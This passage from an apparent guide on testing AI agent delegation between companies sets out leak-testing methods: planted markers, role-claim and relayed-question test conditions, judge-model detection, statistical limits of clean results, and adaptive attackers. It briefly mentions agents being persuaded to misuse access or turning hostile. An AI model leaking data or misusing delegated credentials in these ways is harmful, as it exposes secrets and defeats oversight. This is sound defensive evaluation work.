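Human approval can still be useful. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions, perhaps because approving a plan feels more like a real decision to them. But they may have rejected many plans for reasons other than safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

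The second company's software should refuse any request the rules forbid and ask a person only about the rest, which for most launches is one renewal. An approval should never override the permission table, so if a tired manager approves the wrong request, the worst result is an unnecessary renewal.

### What a record must contain

Investigators of a suspected leak need records of who made the request, who authorised it and what the agent released. The software around the agents should write these records, because an agent's own account may be wrong.

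| Question | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The requesting agent's verified identity, its principal and any agents in between |
| What did they ask for? | The task identifier, the purpose in the grant and the exact tool call |
| Who authorised it? | The grant and rule that applied, the approver's name, what the approver saw and the decision |
| What did the tool do? | The result, with a receipt from the service that made the change |
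| What left the company? | The recipient, the names of the released fields and the time |
| What changed later? | Any withdrawn grant or replaced credential, and the reason |

Kasselman and colleagues set out a similar minimum and add any risk assessment that influenced the decision. They don't list the recipient or the released fields, and without these nobody can tell how serious a leak was.

Approvals and receipts need separate entries, as in Hong's system, because an approval shows that someone allowed a renewal, but only a receipt shows that it took place. Records should also identify each token by a reference or a hash (a short fingerprint of the token), because a log containing working tokens would be worth stealing. Kasselman and colleagues require records to be tamper-evident. One way to do this is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that if an entry is later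 changed, it no longer matches the hash in the next entry.

### Designing a test

The second company should test a copy of the system that has the same model, agent software, instructions and permissions, but no real secrets. The testers first list what the release agent may receive. ConVerse (Gomaa et al.) also pairs each useful private item with an acceptable, less detailed answer, so that a tester can distinguish a good summary from a leak.

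The testers then put a harmless marker wherever a secret or other protected data would be. For the private key, the marker could be a string in the same format that unlocks nothing. Each location should have its own marker, so that the testers can tell where a leaked one came from.

Ordinary conversations serve as controls, as they did in Raghav's study. The other conversations should change one condition at a time, because otherwise nobody can tell what caused a leak.

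| Test conversation | What changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch check | Nothing | The correct date, a renewal if approved, and no marker |
| Long launch check | Ten permitted requests instead of two | The same, then referral to a named person |
| Claimed role | The release agent says it also acts for the security team, but has no new grant | The same as the ordinary check |
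| Relayed question | The question comes through the support agent | The same as the ordinary check |

The testers have to examine every route by which data can leave an agent, including messages, tool calls, shared memory, logs and files. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested groups of agents running on older models such as GPT-4o. Final answers leaked data in 27.2% of runs, but the total rose to 68.9% when messages between agents and shared memory were included. The benchmark counts unnecessary sharing inside one system as a leak, even if no outsider sees the data. In the certificate check, messages between the agents cross a company boundary, so they matter at least as much as the final report.

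Tests should score leaks, completed work and leaks stopped by a filter separately. Ma and colleagues record all three in EAIR. If a filter catches the key marker, nothing has leaked, but the test still shows that the agent can reach a place where it should find no key.

Some of the most useful tests need no conversation. Test software can use the operations agent's credentials to call each tool directly and attempt actions the permission table forbids, such as looking up another customer's website or renewing twice. An agent that had been fully persuaded to misuse its access could make the same calls. The checks are ordinary code, so unlike the model they should produce the same result every time.

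### Finding leaks in the results

The simplest way to find a leak is to search the records for the exact markers. A match is almost never a false alarm, but the search misses paraphrases, hints and values that an agent has written in another form. In the EAIR delegation test, this search would have missed more than half of the leaks.

A second model can check whether a message reveals protected information by paraphrasing it. Guo and colleagues found that their judge agreed with people on 92.0% of 50 tasks and on 95.5% of 157 protected items. But judges make different kinds of mistakes. The judge in *CI-Work* (2026) matched people's consensus in 88% of cases. In 38 of the 43 mismatches, it missed private information that people saw the agent use. The judge in *PrivacyBench* (2025) agreed with people on 93 of 100 conversations but sometimes counted a strong hint as a full leak.

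It makes sense to use both methods, as *Facts Without Rules* (2026) does, without treating either as the truth. Ogundoyin and Ikram search for exact values first, then for structured ones such as payment card numbers, and leave the rest to a judge. They decide separately whether the recipient was entitled to the information. People should also label a sample of the operator's own test conversations, including some that the judge passed, because otherwise nobody will notice what it missed.

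Exact matching does most of the work for the private key, while a judge matters more for facts about other customers or servers.

### What a clean result proves

A test without leaks doesn't show that the leak rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

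p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 100 clean conversations, the limit is about 3%. Over 10,000 similar conversations, a rate of 3% would mean about 300 leaks.

| Conversations, none with a leak | Highest leak rate still plausible | Expected leaks in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 295 |
| 299 | 1.00% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

Missed leaks raise the upper limit on the true leak rate. If the detection method finds only 80% of leaks, 100 conversations with no detected leaks are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.7%.

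Testing becomes much less informative as leaks become rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a run of 520 clean trials is 77% as likely with a harm rate of 0.1% as with one of 0.05%, so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart.

The formula also assumes the trials are independent. Repeating one conversation 100 times mostly shows how the agent handles that conversation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that AI developers' published counts of tasks and attempts often can't be treated as counts of independent trials.

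In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with the automatic check switched on. If all 720 attacks were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4%. But the test consisted of 72 scenarios with ten attempts each, and if the ten attempts at a scenario always had the same outcome, the limit would be about 4%.

### Why an adaptive opponent weakens the limit

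Random tests can understate the risk from an opponent who chooses conversations deliberately. If one kind of conversation in a hundred always makes an agent leak, a random test would find a leak rate of about 1%, but an opponent who discovered that kind of conversation could succeed every time. One model in Raghav's tests showed a similar gap between two approaches. The Trajectory Labs attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so the result doesn't show how the newer ones would fare against an opponent that adapted to them.

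Skilled testers who can change their approach provide better evidence than a fixed list of questions. Using illustrative numbers rather than measurements, Kaur calculates that one attempt by a method that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones is as informative as about 4,400 prompts from a typical fixed test. Even with skilled testers, a clean result applies only to those testers and their methods. Confidence that the private key is safe therefore has to come mainly from keeping it out of reach and from the direct tool tests.

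### When to test again

A test result applies only to the system tested. A new model may respond differently to the same request, a new tool may return a field nobody has reviewed, and new agent software may change what information the model retains. Palo Alto Networks warns that a trusted agent can turn hostile after changing its agent card or how it works.

The second company can detect a changed card by comparing it with the last one it reviewed, but it can't see whether the first company has changed the model behind it. The two companies should agree to announce such changes, and the second company should also test on a schedule in case one goes unannounced. The direct tool tests require few enough resources to run after every update. The full set of test conversations should run again whenever a model, a tool or a peer changes. After a repair, the count of clean conversations restarts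 from zero.

### Accepting or rejecting the certificate check

The second company should reject the delegation if it fails any row below. The 300 conversations are an example, enough to support a claim that the leak rate is below about 1%. More sensitive data would need a larger test.

| Check | Accept if | Reject if |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | No tool available to the agent can read or return it | Any tool can |
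| Permissions | Every direct call outside the permission table fails | One succeeds |
| Approval | The manager decides in the portal, from text that software wrote | An agent can write the request text or the approval |
| Number of approvals | A normal launch needs about one | Routine lookups need approval too |
| Records | Someone who wasn't involved can reconstruct a test conversation from them | The requester, approver, recipient or released fields are missing |
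| Ordinary work | The release agent gets the correct date and any approved renewal | The agent often refuses or gives a wrong date |
| Markers | None reaches the release agent in 300 varied conversations | Any does |
| Length and claimed role | Neither changes what the agent releases | Either does |
| Withdrawal | The next call fails after staff withdraw the grant | Calls still succeed |
| Later changes | Both companies have agreed to announce them and repeat the tests | Either can change its agent without notice |

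Rejection would not have to delay the launch. The release agent can read the expiry date from the website's public certificate, and the release manager can ask the second company's staff to renew it.
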